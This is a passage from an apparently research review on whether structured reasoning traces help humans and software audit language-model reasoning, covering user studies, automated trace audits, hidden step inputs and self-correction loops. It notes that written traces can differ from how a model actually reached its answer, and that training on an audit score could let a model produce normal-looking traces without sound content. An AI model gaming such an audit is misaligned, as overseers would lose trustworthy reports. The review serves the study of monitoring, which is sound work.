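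The reported statistics also appear to contain a mistake. Zhou and colleagues used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether any of several groups differ, on accuracy, localisation and time, and they report the same result for all three (*H*(3) = 13.12, *p* = .004). Three different sets of data would almost never produce identical values, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The result for time is especially doubtful because no pair of layouts differed significantly in time. The main finding depends on the pairwise comparisons for accuracy and localisation, which have separate values.

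A bigger problem for judging the effect of structure is that the interactive layouts had other advantages. Unlike the plain prose, all three put the problem and a summary of its key numbers in a panel beside the solution, gave each variable its own color, and had buttons for moving through the steps.

Interactive prose is a rough control because it had the extras but still presented its solutions in sentences. On average, its users identified the faulty step 13 percentage points more often than readers of plain prose, and the graph's users did so another six points more often. Interactive prose therefore provided about two-thirds of the graph's advantage over plain prose. However, it also splits the text into separate steps, a mild form of structure, and the experiment doesn't show how much that helped compared with the summary or the colors.

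The idea of coloring the variables came partly from *HoT* (2025), which reports a test of colored highlights in ordinary chains of thought. People who saw the highlights took nearly 25 per cent less time to judge an answer, but they also tended to believe it was right. This tendency can't explain the gain in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, because nearly every solution there was wrong and believing them would have lowered the scores. It could do harm in ordinary use, where someone has to catch an occasional wrong answer among many right ones.

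### Six ways to prompt for reasoning

Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve 140 problems under six different prompts and kept 27 that it answered correctly every time. The problems came from GSM8K, from BBH (a collection of logic and symbol puzzles) and from HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. The six formats were:

- a direct answer, with no request for reasoning
- a plain chain of thought, prompted by "Let's think step by step"
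- self-consistency, which samples several chains and takes the majority answer
- Plan-and-Solve, which writes a plan and then carries it out
- Least-to-Most, which breaks the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order
- Buffer of Thoughts, which retrieves a general template for the type of problem and fills it in.

Participants saw all six formats presented as numbered steps. The more structured ones were prose organized in a particular way, and none of the six was a table, checklist or graph.

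To test how well people find errors, the researchers changed one step in some of the traces, inserting either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Each of the 50 participants saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without. For each trace, they could name a faulty step or choose "No error" or "I cannot determine".

| Format | Flawed traces flagged | Correct step named, when a step was chosen | Sound traces flagged (false alarms) | Votes for most helpful overall |
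|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Plain chain of thought | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Self-consistency | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Least-to-Most | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

The plain chain of thought had the highest localisation rate (95.5 per cent) and the lowest false alarm rate (7.7 per cent). Plan-and-Solve had 57.1 per cent localisation and 19.2 per cent false alarms. Least-to-Most was nearly as good for localisation (90.5 per cent) but had the highest false alarm rate (20.8 per cent).

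People noticed that something was wrong about equally often in every format, between 92 and 96 per cent of the time, with the plain chain lowest by a trivial margin. The formats differed in how often people could say where the error was. The localisation figures leave out anyone who missed the error or couldn't choose a step, but the order stays the same as a share of all flawed traces. On that basis, people located the error in 88 per cent of plain chains, 73 per cent of Least-to-Most traces and 50 per cent of Plan-and-Solve traces.

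Lim and colleagues also asked which steps mattered most. Participants noticed a change of direction in 60 and 64 per cent of responses for the formats with a plan or template, against 58 per cent for the plain chain. But dividing an argument into labelled parts did not make its most important step more obvious. Participants agreed only weakly about which step was key. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, no format scored above 0.37, and Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts scored lowest, at 0.19 and 0.11.

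### Small numbers and repeated problems

The false-alarm result is very weak. Plan-and-Solve had five false alarms in 26 and the plain chain had two, a difference of only three responses. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about 42 per cent of the time. Some of the false alarms may also have been expressions of uncertainty, because Lim and colleagues counted "I cannot determine" as flagging an error.

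The localisation result is stronger. If every response were independent, a gap as large as 21 of 22 against 12 of 21 would occur by chance only about 0.4 per cent of the time. But the responses weren't fully independent, because the errors in plain chains and Plan-and-Solve traces came from six problems. Each format's score therefore depends on six planted mistakes, and one or two awkwardly placed ones could make a format look much worse than it is.

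There is some sign that this happened. Participants who located an error then had to classify it, for example as a wrong calculation or a wrong assumption. With the plain chain, 10 of 21 classified it as the researchers had, compared with none of the 12 with Plan-and-Solve. Perhaps plans make errors hard to describe, or the planted errors in those traces were unclear. Either possibility is a reason to treat the 57 per cent figure with some caution.

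The researchers also planted errors unevenly. In HotPotQA problems, they put them only in Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts traces, so the plain chain's localisation score comes entirely from math and logic puzzles. The comparison with Plan-and-Solve is fair in this respect because its score has the same limit, but the comparison with Least-to-Most is unfair because that score also includes HotPotQA problems.

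Participants also saw the same problem six times, which makes the results harder to interpret. After reading one sound solution, they knew the answer and roughly how to reach it, so they could spot an error in the next trace by comparing the two. This may be why they noticed nearly every error. Lim and colleagues randomized the order, so no format should have had a systematic advantage, but checking a sixth solution to a familiar problem is easier than checking the only solution one sees.

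### Why the results might differ

Zhou and colleagues held the reasoning fixed, so every layout contained the same steps, with the mistake in the same place. Lim and colleagues generated a different trace with each prompt. They point out that the traces differed in length, wording and detail, and that some of the effects may come from the prompts instead of the formats.

A plan can make an error harder to locate because the same mistake may appear in two steps. In the example of the shop that receives three boxes of 12 pens, a Plan-and-Solve trace might list "four boxes" among the facts in step 1 and calculate 4 × 12 = 48 in step 3. A reader who points to step 3 has noticed the mistake but gets no credit for locating it. In a plain chain, "Four boxes with 12 pens in each make 48 pens" puts the wrong fact and its result in the same step. This is only a guess, but it would explain why the table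 shows people noticing errors in Plan-and-Solve traces and then naming the wrong step.

The mix of sound and flawed solutions may also explain part of the conflict over accuracy. Lim and colleagues' participants flagged 14 of 73 sound traces across the three formats with plans, subquestions or templates, compared with 2 of 26 plain chains. If structure does make people quicker to see errors, including errors that aren't there, it will raise accuracy on a test in which 90 per cent of solutions are wrong and lower it on a test with an even mix. But the mix wouldn't explain why Zhou and colleagues' graph users were better at naming the faulty step.

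The two findings are therefore compatible. A well-designed display probably does help people find the faulty step in a short math solution. There is no good evidence that prompting a model to plan or split up its reasoning helps them, and there is some evidence that planning hurts. A better test, which neither team ran, would show the same solutions as bare prose, a numbered list, a table and a graph, without summaries or colors, and with half of the solutions error-free.

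### Following a table without checking it

Neither experiment included tables, but *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) tested table-based explanations on people, using a different task. Its system, Plan-of-SQLs, answers questions about an existing table. A language model breaks each question into small steps in plain English, such as "Select rows where opponents = 0", and translates each step into a database command. Ordinary software then runs the commands in order. The explanation is a series of intermediate tables, with the rows and columns used in each step highlighted in yellow and the cells that met its condition in green.

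Thirty-two computer science students saw a table, a statement about it and an explanation, then predicted the model's verdict on whether the statement was true. They were right 93.0 per cent of the time with Plan-of-SQLs and 83.7 to 86.5 per cent of the time with three other methods. One of these was Chain-of-Table, at 84.3 per cent. Its developers had not tested its tables on people.

This shows that people can follow the tables, but not that they can find errors in them. If a step selects the wrong rows and the model therefore answers "false", a participant who follows that step and predicts "false" is marked correct. Participants also chose which method to use and could return for more sessions, so the groups may have differed in ability, which makes the comparison between methods less reliable.

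Nguyen and colleagues tested whether explanations help a judge assess the model's answer, but they used language models as the judges. With three OpenAI models as judges, Plan-of-SQLs gave the best results on statements about tables, by 2 to 15 points. With two open models, its lead over the next-best method was only about one point. The researchers suggest that language models could replace people in such evaluations, because people and models agreed on up to 91 per cent of predictions. But those were predictions of answers, so the agreement doesn't show that people and models would catch the same mistakes.

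*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit with graphs. The system combines 12 chains of thought from four models into a graph, merging steps that make the same point and labeling each step with the number of chains that contain it. The user sees the best-supported route to the majority answer next to the best-supported route to the competing answer. Eighteen graduate students compared this graph with the 12 chains plus a tally of their answers, and with a transcript of models debating the question.

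The students had to identify the main point behind the majority answer and where the two sides diverged. They did this about equally well with the graph (82 per cent), the chains (82) and the debate (79). They rated the effort 2.5 out of 5 with the graph and 4 with the chains, and took a median of 3.4 minutes per question with the graph and 5.1 with the chains. The time difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .06). Some of it surely came from having less to read, because the graph version left out the original chains. The majority answer was wrong in half of the questions, but the researchers never asked the students whether it was right.

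Parulekar and colleagues also asked participants to compare the extracted steps with the original text. Participants judged 64 per cent of the steps fully supported by the text, 32 per cent partly supported and 3 per cent unsupported. Someone who checks the graph, or any other structure added afterward, is therefore checking a paraphrase, which may change or omit an error in the original reasoning.

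### Traces with a hundred steps

The traces in the two main experiments were short, with about four steps on average in one and four to seven in the other. A reasoning model working on a hard problem may write a hundred or more steps, including false starts and corrections. If structure helps people check reasoning, it should help most with these longer traces.

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, asked nine experienced users to look for errors in a long trace. The users complained about its length and repetition, and several couldn't connect conclusions to the premises behind them because the model kept revising earlier claims. They also searched differently, with one starting with the plan, another going to key assumptions and results, and a third looking for places where the model repeated itself.

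The researchers then built ReasonDiag, an interactive display for such traces. It places every step on a line and draws red arcs from each suspected error to the later steps that depend on it. An outline below this diagram groups the steps into sections, and a third panel shows the original text. Software flags the suspected errors by looking up factual claims online and using a logic solver to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises.

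In one session, a mathematics student examining a 97-step calculation followed the red links backward from the final answer to a subtraction where the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there. In another, a machine-learning student looked at a question about baseball statistics. The model had first recalled a figure with the words "but I'm not sure", then several steps later treated it as established. Such a change is easy to miss when the two passages are far apart, but the links made it visible.

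These are good illustrations of how a graph could help, but the evaluation didn't measure whether it does. Sixteen people got a guided tour of ReasonDiag and used it on two cases before rating it 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps and 6.00 for judging correctness. These ratings show that the participants liked the tool. Chen and colleagues say that it helps "compared to reading plain texts alone", but no group read plain text, and the researchers don't report how many errors the participants found.

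The automatic flags make this gap more serious. In a separate test on 13 traces, they covered about 80 per cent of the errors that human annotators had marked, but only about 31 per cent of the flagged steps were wrong. Chen and colleagues argue that this trade-off is right because dismissing a false flag takes less work than searching a long trace for a missed error. That is reasonable if users do dismiss the false flags, but some may believe them, and ratings of the tool can't measure how often this happens.

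The graph also became hard to read when many steps depended on one another. One participant said it was "impossible to tell which node connects to which". A graph could help most with very long traces, but those also make it the most crowded.

### What people like and what they trust

People generally like structured layouts. Fourteen of Parulekar and colleagues' 18 participants preferred the graph for future use. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, plain prose got the lowest ratings, and the graph got the highest for understanding, spotting errors and overall satisfaction. Those ratings generally matched performance. But when Zhou and colleagues asked whether people would want to study math with the layout they had used, interactive prose rated higher than the graph, despite its lower scores for finding errors. Each person in this experiment used only one layout, so the ratings aren't direct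 comparisons.

Participants in Lim and colleagues' study compared formats, and the researchers report a sharp split between preference and performance. The overall vote only weakly supports that claim. Plan-and-Solve received 13 votes, the plain chain and Least-to-Most received 11 each, and five people saw no difference.

Answers to the more specific questions were mixed. Lim and colleagues write that participants rated Least-to-Most best for detecting and locating errors, but in their own data the plain chain won on detecting errors by 16 votes to 9. Least-to-Most won on locating errors by 13 to 10, and participants' actual performance at locating them was second best with that format. People's impressions were therefore roughly right in these two cases. The mismatch was clearer for Plan-and-Solve, which received the most votes (16) for making people confident about whether to trust the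 reasoning, although participants who picked out a faulty step in it were wrong nearly half the time.

Participants also rated how much they would rely on each format. The plain chain scored highest, at 4.04 out of 5, followed by Plan-and-Solve at 3.88. Participants were least inclined to double-check Plan-and-Solve, though the differences were small compared with the variation between people. These ratings are not evidence that any format produces misplaced trust, because they came from a different problem whose traces contained no planted errors.

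Measuring misplaced trust requires wrong answers, preferably to problems that people can't solve themselves. GSM8K problems are too easy for this, because an undergraduate can check a solution by doing the arithmetic. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates questions from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation, and participants earned a bonus for judging the answers correctly. In the table below, the rate for wrong answers is calculated from the precision and recall that Palod and colleagues report.

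| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures support this fairly well for one-sided arguments, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but less well for full traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only two. Even so, people who read a full trace accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Participants rated traces and summaries the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer,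 although the full trace tied for the best accuracy.

People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against the answer. The drop from 53 to 47 per cent is only six or seven judgements out of about a hundred, so the result needs to be replicated. The format is a very simple schema, with one slot for each side. Unlike the layouts in the other experiments, it required a second model, DeepSeek V3, to write down reasons to doubt R1's answer. That may matter more than tables or graphs do, because a neater display of R1's own reasoning would not have supplied those reasons.

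## Can software audit a structured trace?

Software can apply the same test to every step of thousands of traces, and fatigue and confident wording don't affect its results. It has to find the steps first, and a fixed format makes that easier. Experiments since 2024 show that a program can detect when a model has departed from a prescribed procedure, and that traces with some kinds of departure have wrong answers much more often than other traces. Many traces with wrong answers still pass, because a model can follow the format exactly and make a mistake that the audit doesn't test for.

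### A log without a program

Cohen and Cohen use a method called Program Trace Prompting to get a model to write program-like traces. The user first writes a small Python program, called a mock, that reproduces a few worked examples. Where a step needs general knowledge, the mock looks up the answer in a short list, so it works only on those examples. Running it prints a trace of each one. The prompt contains these traces and a short description of each step, including its input and output types, but none of the code. The model then gets a new question and predicts what the program would have printed.

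One of the tasks is to decide whether a sentence about sports is plausible. For "Lionel Messi hit a home run", a trace in this style would be:

```
Calling sport_for('Lionel Messi')...
...sport_for returned 'soccer'
Calling sport_for('hit a home run')...
...sport_for returned 'baseball'
Calling consistent_sports('soccer', 'baseball')...
...consistent_sports returned False
```

With an Anthropic Sonnet model from 2024, the method averaged 86.4 per cent accuracy over 23 varied tasks, compared with 85.5 per cent for an ordinary chain of thought. The method was significantly better on three tasks and significantly worse on two. The model never invented a step name, and 99.3 per cent of its calls were well formed, so software could read almost everything it wrote.

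Cohen and Cohen then examined a sample of traces that ended in a wrong answer. In 78 per cent of them, some step had a clearly wrong output, such as a soccer player assigned to rugby. In the other 22 per cent, the annotators could find no such step, and the error was in how the steps fitted together. Usually the model had copied a value from the wrong place. For example, one step returned "soccer", but the step that should have received it got "rugby". Even careful readers find such errors hard to spot. A program should catch this copying error easily, because it only has to compare two strings.

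The format suited large models better than small ones. Several smaller open models scored 9 to 13 points lower with it than with prose.

### Training a small model to use the format

Leng and colleagues, a team that included both Cohens, removed the need for worked examples in the prompt by training Semi-Structured Reasoning Models to write the same kind of trace. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning first taught it to imitate traces in the required format. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct answers to problems with known solutions.

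They also gave a second copy of the model equivalent training in prose, which makes the comparison fairer than most in this field. On medical scores that follow a set of rules, the structured model was right 43.2 per cent of the time and the prose model 38.4. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the structured model scored 34.3 per cent and the prose model 38.4. Both gaps are small. The rule-based test has 380 questions and the usual GPQA test set has 198, so the structured model got about 18 more answers right on the first and about eight fewer on the second. These results suggest that the format did little harm to accuracy overall, and that it may suit tasks with a fixed procedure better than open-ended ones.

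These figures and the audit results below come from the paper's first version, from May 2025. A later version extends the evaluation to ten benchmarks and reports strong performance across them.

### Counting the rules

The medical questions each give a patient's notes and ask for a standard score or measurement. Some scores add up points for rules that the patient meets. One of the simplest is qSOFA, which doctors use to spot patients at risk from an infection. It gives one point each for a breathing rate of at least 22, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and an altered mental state. Take an alert patient with a breathing rate of 24 and a blood pressure of 95, whose score should be 2. A faulty trace, invented here for illustration, might run:

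```
Calling list_rules('qSOFA')...
...list_rules returned ['breathing', 'blood pressure', 'mental state']
Calling apply_rule('breathing', notes)...
...apply_rule returned 1
Calling apply_rule('mental state', notes)...
...apply_rule returned 0
Calling add_points([1, 0])...
...add_points returned 1
```

Every line is true. The patient does breathe fast and is alert, and one plus zero is one. But the model listed three rules and applied two. An audit can find this without any medical knowledge:

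```
listed  = length of the list that list_rules returned   → 3
applied = number of apply_rule steps                    → 2
flag the trace if listed ≠ applied                      → flagged
```

Leng and colleagues use the term "structured audit" for a check in which someone who knows the task writes a query for a specific fault and software runs the query on every trace.

On the rule-based scores, 14.0 per cent of traces failed the test for one evaluation per rule. Those traces had the right answer 21 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for traces that passed. Failing the audit is therefore a strong warning of a wrong answer, but passing is only weak reassurance, because more than half of the traces that passed also had wrong answers. The audit flagged only about a fifth of all the wrong answers.

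It also flagged about 7 per cent of the right answers, but these may not be false alarms. If the patient above had normal blood pressure, the skipped rule would have added no points and the score would have been right anyway. The model would still have left out a required step, which an auditor would surely want to know.

A count is a crude test because a trace that applied the breathing rule twice and skipped blood pressure would pass. A query that matched the rules by name would catch that error. But if the model had left blood pressure off its own list, the names would still match, and only an audit with an independent copy of the rules could find the omission.

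A second structured audit was less useful. Software recalculated the arithmetic in each trace for medical formulas, such as body mass index, and 49 per cent of traces failed. Yet the failed traces had correct final answers almost as often as those that passed, because the benchmark accepts a formula answer within 5 per cent of the reference and the audit was much stricter. For example, a person who weighs 70 kilograms and is 1.75 meters tall has a body mass index of 22.857. If a model writes 22.8, the trace fails the audit even though the benchmark accepts the answer. The audit did detect arithmetic errors, as intended, but most were too small to matter.

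### Correct sums in the wrong plan

Even a well-adjusted arithmetic check misses many wrong solutions, because a solution can be wrong when all its equations are true. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) used text patterns to extract the equations from prose solutions to GSM8K school math problems, and algebra software to test them. In 67.1 per cent of the wrong solutions, every equation was true.

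In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, earning $18. The model multiplied 16 by three, subtracted three and then four, and doubled the result to get $82. The answer was wrong even though the arithmetic was correct, the model used every number in the question, and each step started from a value given in the question or produced by an earlier step.

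Hegde built a detector that combined the equation checks with other signs of this kind and with the wording of the trace. It flagged 540 of 1,319 solutions, and 87.6 per cent of those were wrong. This is not much better than flagging at random, which would have been right about 72 per cent of the time, because 72 per cent of all the solutions were wrong. The detector flagged only 12 per cent of the traces in which the model had correctly carried out a mistaken plan, compared with 18.3 per cent of correct traces.

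The model was Llama 2 7B, which is very weak by current standards, so the exact share will differ for newer models. It could well be higher, because stronger models make fewer arithmetic errors, and more of their remaining errors may come from a misread question or a bad plan.

To catch such errors, Hegde tested the trace against the model's own behavior. Software turned the equations into a formula, changed one number in the question, and calculated the formula's new result. The model then answered the changed question. With eggs at $5 instead of $2, the formula from the faulty trace gives $205, but the model answered $450, so it had not followed the same procedure again. Among the 847 questions where this test was possible, solutions that passed were right 60.6 per cent of the time, compared with 31.6 per cent overall. The test rejected 81.4 per cent of solutions with a bad plan or a misread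 question. It also rejected 45.5 per cent of correct solutions, because a model this unreliable often fails the changed question even after solving the original.

Software can check much more when the whole problem has a formal version. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports an audit of a model trained to solve logic problems and rewarded only for correct final answers. A parser extracted each assertion that something has or lacks an attribute, leaving out suppositions, and a theorem prover tested whether the assertion followed from the known facts. The model failed 10.6 per cent of the time on a strict test of whether its reasoning supported its answers. The true failure rate is probably lower, because the test also rejected valid arguments that skipped a step or worked by elimination. A model trained directly on reference proofs failed about 2 per cent of the time.

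A patient's notes have no such formal version, and deciding whether they support the claim "the patient is confused" requires interpreting their meaning. Designers usually give that judgment to a language model. *VeryTrace*, for instance, describes mechanical checks for calculations and for the order in which steps depend on one another, and a language model that judges the remaining inferences.

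*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a more quantitative design. Each step in the trace has a claim, the passages it cites, and optionally a confidence *o*. A separate verifier labels the claim as supported by the text, contradicted, absent from it or impossible to verify. The verifier also estimates the probability that the claim holds twice, once with the cited passages blacked out (*p*₀) and once with the full text (*p*₁). The audit then compares two distances between probabilities:

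required = KL(*o* ‖ *p*₀)  observed = KL(*p*₁ ‖ *p*₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here each distribution covers two outcomes: the claim is true or it is false. If the observed distance is smaller than the required one, the cited evidence doesn't justify the stated confidence. Suppose a model is 95 per cent confident that a patient is confused, and the verifier's estimate rises from 50 per cent without the cited sentence to 70 per cent with it. The required distance, between 50 and 95 per cent, is 0.71 bits. The observed distance, between 50 and 70 per cent, is only 0.12 bits, so the step fails. This test catches citations that look relevant but add little, although it depends on the quality of the verifier's estimates.

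### Learning what a normal trace looks like

Structured audits need someone to think of each fault in advance. Leng and colleagues also tried a "typicality audit", which doesn't require this. It first reduces each trace to the names of its steps in order, removing all inputs and outputs. The faulty qSOFA trace becomes `list_rules, apply_rule, apply_rule, add_points`. A probability model learns from many such sequences which ones are common, and the audit treats uncommon ones as suspect.

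One simple model of this kind looks only at neighboring steps. It gives a sequence of steps *s*₁ to *sₙ* the probability

*P*(*s*₁, …, *sₙ*) = *P*(*s*₁) × *P*(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × *P*(*sₙ* | *sₙ*₋₁)

where each factor is how often one step follows another in the collection. If `add_points` almost always comes after `apply_rule`, a trace that goes straight from `list_rules` to `add_points` gets a very low probability, and no one has to write a rule against it.

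The idea goes back to Program Trace Prompting. Cohen and Cohen used entropy to measure how much the sequence of steps varied within each task, with zero meaning that every trace had the same sequence. The three tasks with the most errors in how steps fitted together were among the six with the most varied sequences. Across tasks, this kind of error had a correlation of 0.51 with variety and 0.04 with the number of steps. Long procedures apparently weren't a problem for the model as long as the sequence of steps stayed the same.

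The typicality audit worked well on the medical formulas. Leng and colleagues divided the traces into thirds by typicality. Under one of their probability models, accuracy was 0.72 in the least typical third and 0.97 in the most typical third.

The low probabilities may partly reflect hard questions rather than bad reasoning, because some formulas are harder than others and may need unusual sequences of steps. Comparing several traces for the same question would separate the two explanations. In addition, when the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 3.5 to use the format, its typical traces for the rule-based scores were no more accurate than its unusual ones. A team that wants to rely on typicality therefore has to test it for each combination of model and task, using answers already known to be right or wrong.

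Other researchers have found related patterns in ordinary prose by labeling its parts. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) divides 500 traces from five open reasoning models into episodes such as reading, answering and verifying. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict from these labels whether the answer was correct. Traces in which verification came straight after reading the problem or giving an answer were more likely to end in a correct answer.

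In *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) compared models' math solutions with reference solutions to the same problems by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. A language model labeled each step of a solution as one of 20 activities, such as "Apply Theorem" or "Check Validity". Software then aligned the sequence of labels with the reference and scored the match, with a technique that businesses use to check whether the record of a process, such as handling an order, matches the intended one. For all four models tested, correct solutions matched the reference significantly better than incorrect ones.

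They then used the score as a reward in training. With one training method, average accuracy over five math tests rose from 17.2 to 32.5 per cent, and with another it fell from 22.3 to 20.8 per cent. Even if accuracy improves, training on the score is a bad idea for anyone who wants to keep using it as an audit, because the model can learn to produce a normal-looking sequence whether or not the content is sound.

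### What to do with a flagged trace

One use for an audit is to have the model try again whenever its trace fails. Leng and colleagues retried flagged traces and found no significant improvement over taking the model's first answer. Hegde found the same with retries on GSM8K, and explained why a fairly accurate detector may not help.

Let π be the share of flagged answers that are wrong. A retry corrects a wrong answer with probability *R* and spoils a right one with probability *D*. For each flagged answer, the expected gain is π*R* and the expected loss is (1 − π)*D*, so retrying pays only if

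π > *D* / (*R* + *D*)

In Hegde's experiment, *R* was 12.3 per cent. Even a perfect detector that used the same 540 retries all on wrong answers would have corrected only about 66 of the 1,319 answers, raising accuracy by five percentage points. The model usually failed again because it had no correct beginning to build on.

By this formula, retrying looks more promising for the rule-counting audit on medical scores, because 79 per cent of the traces it flagged were wrong. Retrying those cases would raise accuracy unless it spoiled right answers at nearly four times the rate at which it corrected wrong ones. But the audit flagged so few traces that overall accuracy would rise by less than four percentage points if retrying corrected a third of the wrong ones and spoiled nothing. For now, it is probably better to send flagged cases to a person, who can look up details such as the patient's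 blood pressure.

### Inputs that a step doesn't declare

A structured audit can establish whether the written trace follows a prescribed procedure. A trace can fail the audit even when the final score is right, and passing doesn't establish that the procedure produced the answer. An experiment by Cohen and Cohen shows how much a written trace can differ from the way the model actually reached its answer.

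They took the sports task and changed the step that compares two sports so that it received only the second one. The step in the Messi example would become `consistent_sports('baseball')`, which nobody could answer from that input alone. The model made three errors in 190 questions with the changed step and five with the original. When it wrote the step's result, "soccer" was still in the text a few lines above, and the model evidently used it. The format lists each step's inputs, but the model can still use everything else in the text. An audit that counted steps and checked their names would have passed these traces.

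The researchers then enforced the declared input by running the broken step alone in a fresh prompt, putting its output back into the trace, and letting the model continue. The isolated step agreed with the original only 56.8 per cent of the time, so it had lost information it needed. Final accuracy was still 97.4 per cent, because the model often added a second comparison, with the whole trace in view, and used that result.

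Cohen and Cohen call a step modular if its output depends only on the type of step and its declared inputs. In symbols, for step *i* with name *Fᵢ*, inputs *Xᵢ* and output *Yᵢ*,

*P*(*Yᵢ* | *Fᵢ*, *Xᵢ*) = *P*(*Yᵢ* | everything in the trace up to that point)

To test this, they applied the same replacement procedure to steps that nobody had sabotaged. They recorded accuracy, the number of steps and the order of step names, because a model that repairs the damage may show it in the number or order of steps. They detected nothing from accuracy alone. On the other measures, replacing a step significantly changed the rest of the trace for only 3 of 25 steps from the language tasks, and one of those changes may have been a side effect of stopping and restarting the model. Among the algorithmic tasks, a step that evaluates "not" in logical expressions clearly failed the test, and several other results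 were ambiguous.

Most of the steps tested seem to do roughly what their labels describe, which is more than anyone can show for a sentence in a prose chain. But the test can only reveal hidden inputs, not prove that there are none, and a larger sample might have exposed more. Some steps also seem to use the surrounding text: on 16 steps that ordinary code could mark, accuracy was 97.5 per cent inside a full trace and 91.0 per cent in isolation.

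Even if every step were fully modular, a model could apply every medical rule correctly and still take its final score directly from the patient's notes rather than from the results of those steps.

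## Can models find and repair mistakes better when steps are separated?

When Hegde had a model retry its flagged math solutions, most retries failed because the model had no correct beginning to build on. A model that could identify its first wrong step could keep everything before it and redo only the rest. Models seem to locate mistakes better when their steps are separate, but separation helps them much less with deciding whether an answer is wrong. Another approach translates the steps into a formal language so that software can do some of the checking. This has worked well for planning tasks, but the translator can fix an error without reporting it, so the software does not detect it.

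### Returning to the last good step

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, describe a method called Thought-ICS, short for Iterative Correction Sampling of Thoughts. It uses ordinary models without further training. A program around the model runs a loop:

1. It asks the model for its next step only, "one observation, calculation, or deduction". It adds the step to the text and asks again, until the model gives a final answer.
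2. A verifier, which may be the model itself, judges whether the answer is right. If so, the loop ends.
3. Otherwise the model sees its own steps as a numbered list and names the first wrong one.
4. The program deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from the steps that remain. The loop then goes back to the verifier.

One of the paper's examples is a physics question about how fast particles must travel for two-thirds of them to reach a detector before they decay. The model's first answer was wrong, and it flagged step 10, where it had drawn its conclusion, as the mistake. It kept steps 1 to 9 and got the same wrong answer, because the real mistake was in one of those steps. It then flagged step 6, where it had set up an inequality backwards. Starting again from step 5, it used the law of exponential decay and got the right answer.

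The experiments covered eight open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-OSS families, with 3 to 120 billion parameters. The six benchmarks were three sets of competition math problems, one set of arithmetic word problems, one set of commonsense questions, and GPQA. Each model attempted 100 problems from every benchmark except one, which has only 40.

### Naming a step or quoting a passage

For comparison, the researchers ran the same loop on an ordinary chain of thought. Because the prose had no numbered steps, the model had to quote the passage containing the error, and the program cut the text there. If the program couldn't find the quotation, the model started over.

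Three stronger models (Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini) supplied the reference location of each first error. A cut counted as clean if the part the model kept contained no errors. Cuts were clean 60 to 80 per cent of the time with separate steps, compared with 30 to 45 per cent with prose.

This is good evidence that the format helps, but it is less precise than it looks. The three reference models all chose the same step only 51 per cent of the time. A model could get a perfect score for clean cuts by always choosing step 1, though the larger models' choices clustered around the reference step, so excessive caution doesn't explain their results. The prose format also required models to copy a passage word for word, which is harder than giving a number, and only a third of the prose cases produced a usable position for both the model and the reference. A fairer test would be to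 number the sentences of a finished chain of thought and have the model choose one. This would show whether a model has to write its steps separately or whether labels added afterward work just as well.

Clean cuts made the next attempt two to four times as likely to succeed, but the difference was only about five percentage points. This suggests that roughly nine in ten attempts failed even after a clean cut.

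The first error is hard to find partly because a mistake may look fine when the model makes it. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first step a checker rejects may only be where an earlier error becomes visible. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which uses self-localisation in training, therefore tells the model to find "the originating step, not just the symptom".

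### When an answer key says that the answer is wrong

Samanta and colleagues report that Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 20 to 40 per cent over a plain chain of thought. This result depends on an oracle, an answer key that shows whether the final answer is right but not where the error is. The gain was much smaller when the models judged their own answers. The table averages the reported scores over all eight models. The oracle results cover five benchmarks and the self-judged results cover six, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

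| Who judges the answer | Prose, first answer | Prose, after correction | Separate steps, first answer | Separate steps, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 40.6% | 50.2% | 48.5% | 67.3% |
| The model itself | 45.6% | 46.6% | 52.2% | 53.5% |

With the oracle, the corrected structured answers scored about 27 points higher than the first prose answers. Eight of those points came before any correction, because the models gave better first answers when they wrote one step at a time. Correction added the other 19, roughly double the 10 or so points it added in prose.

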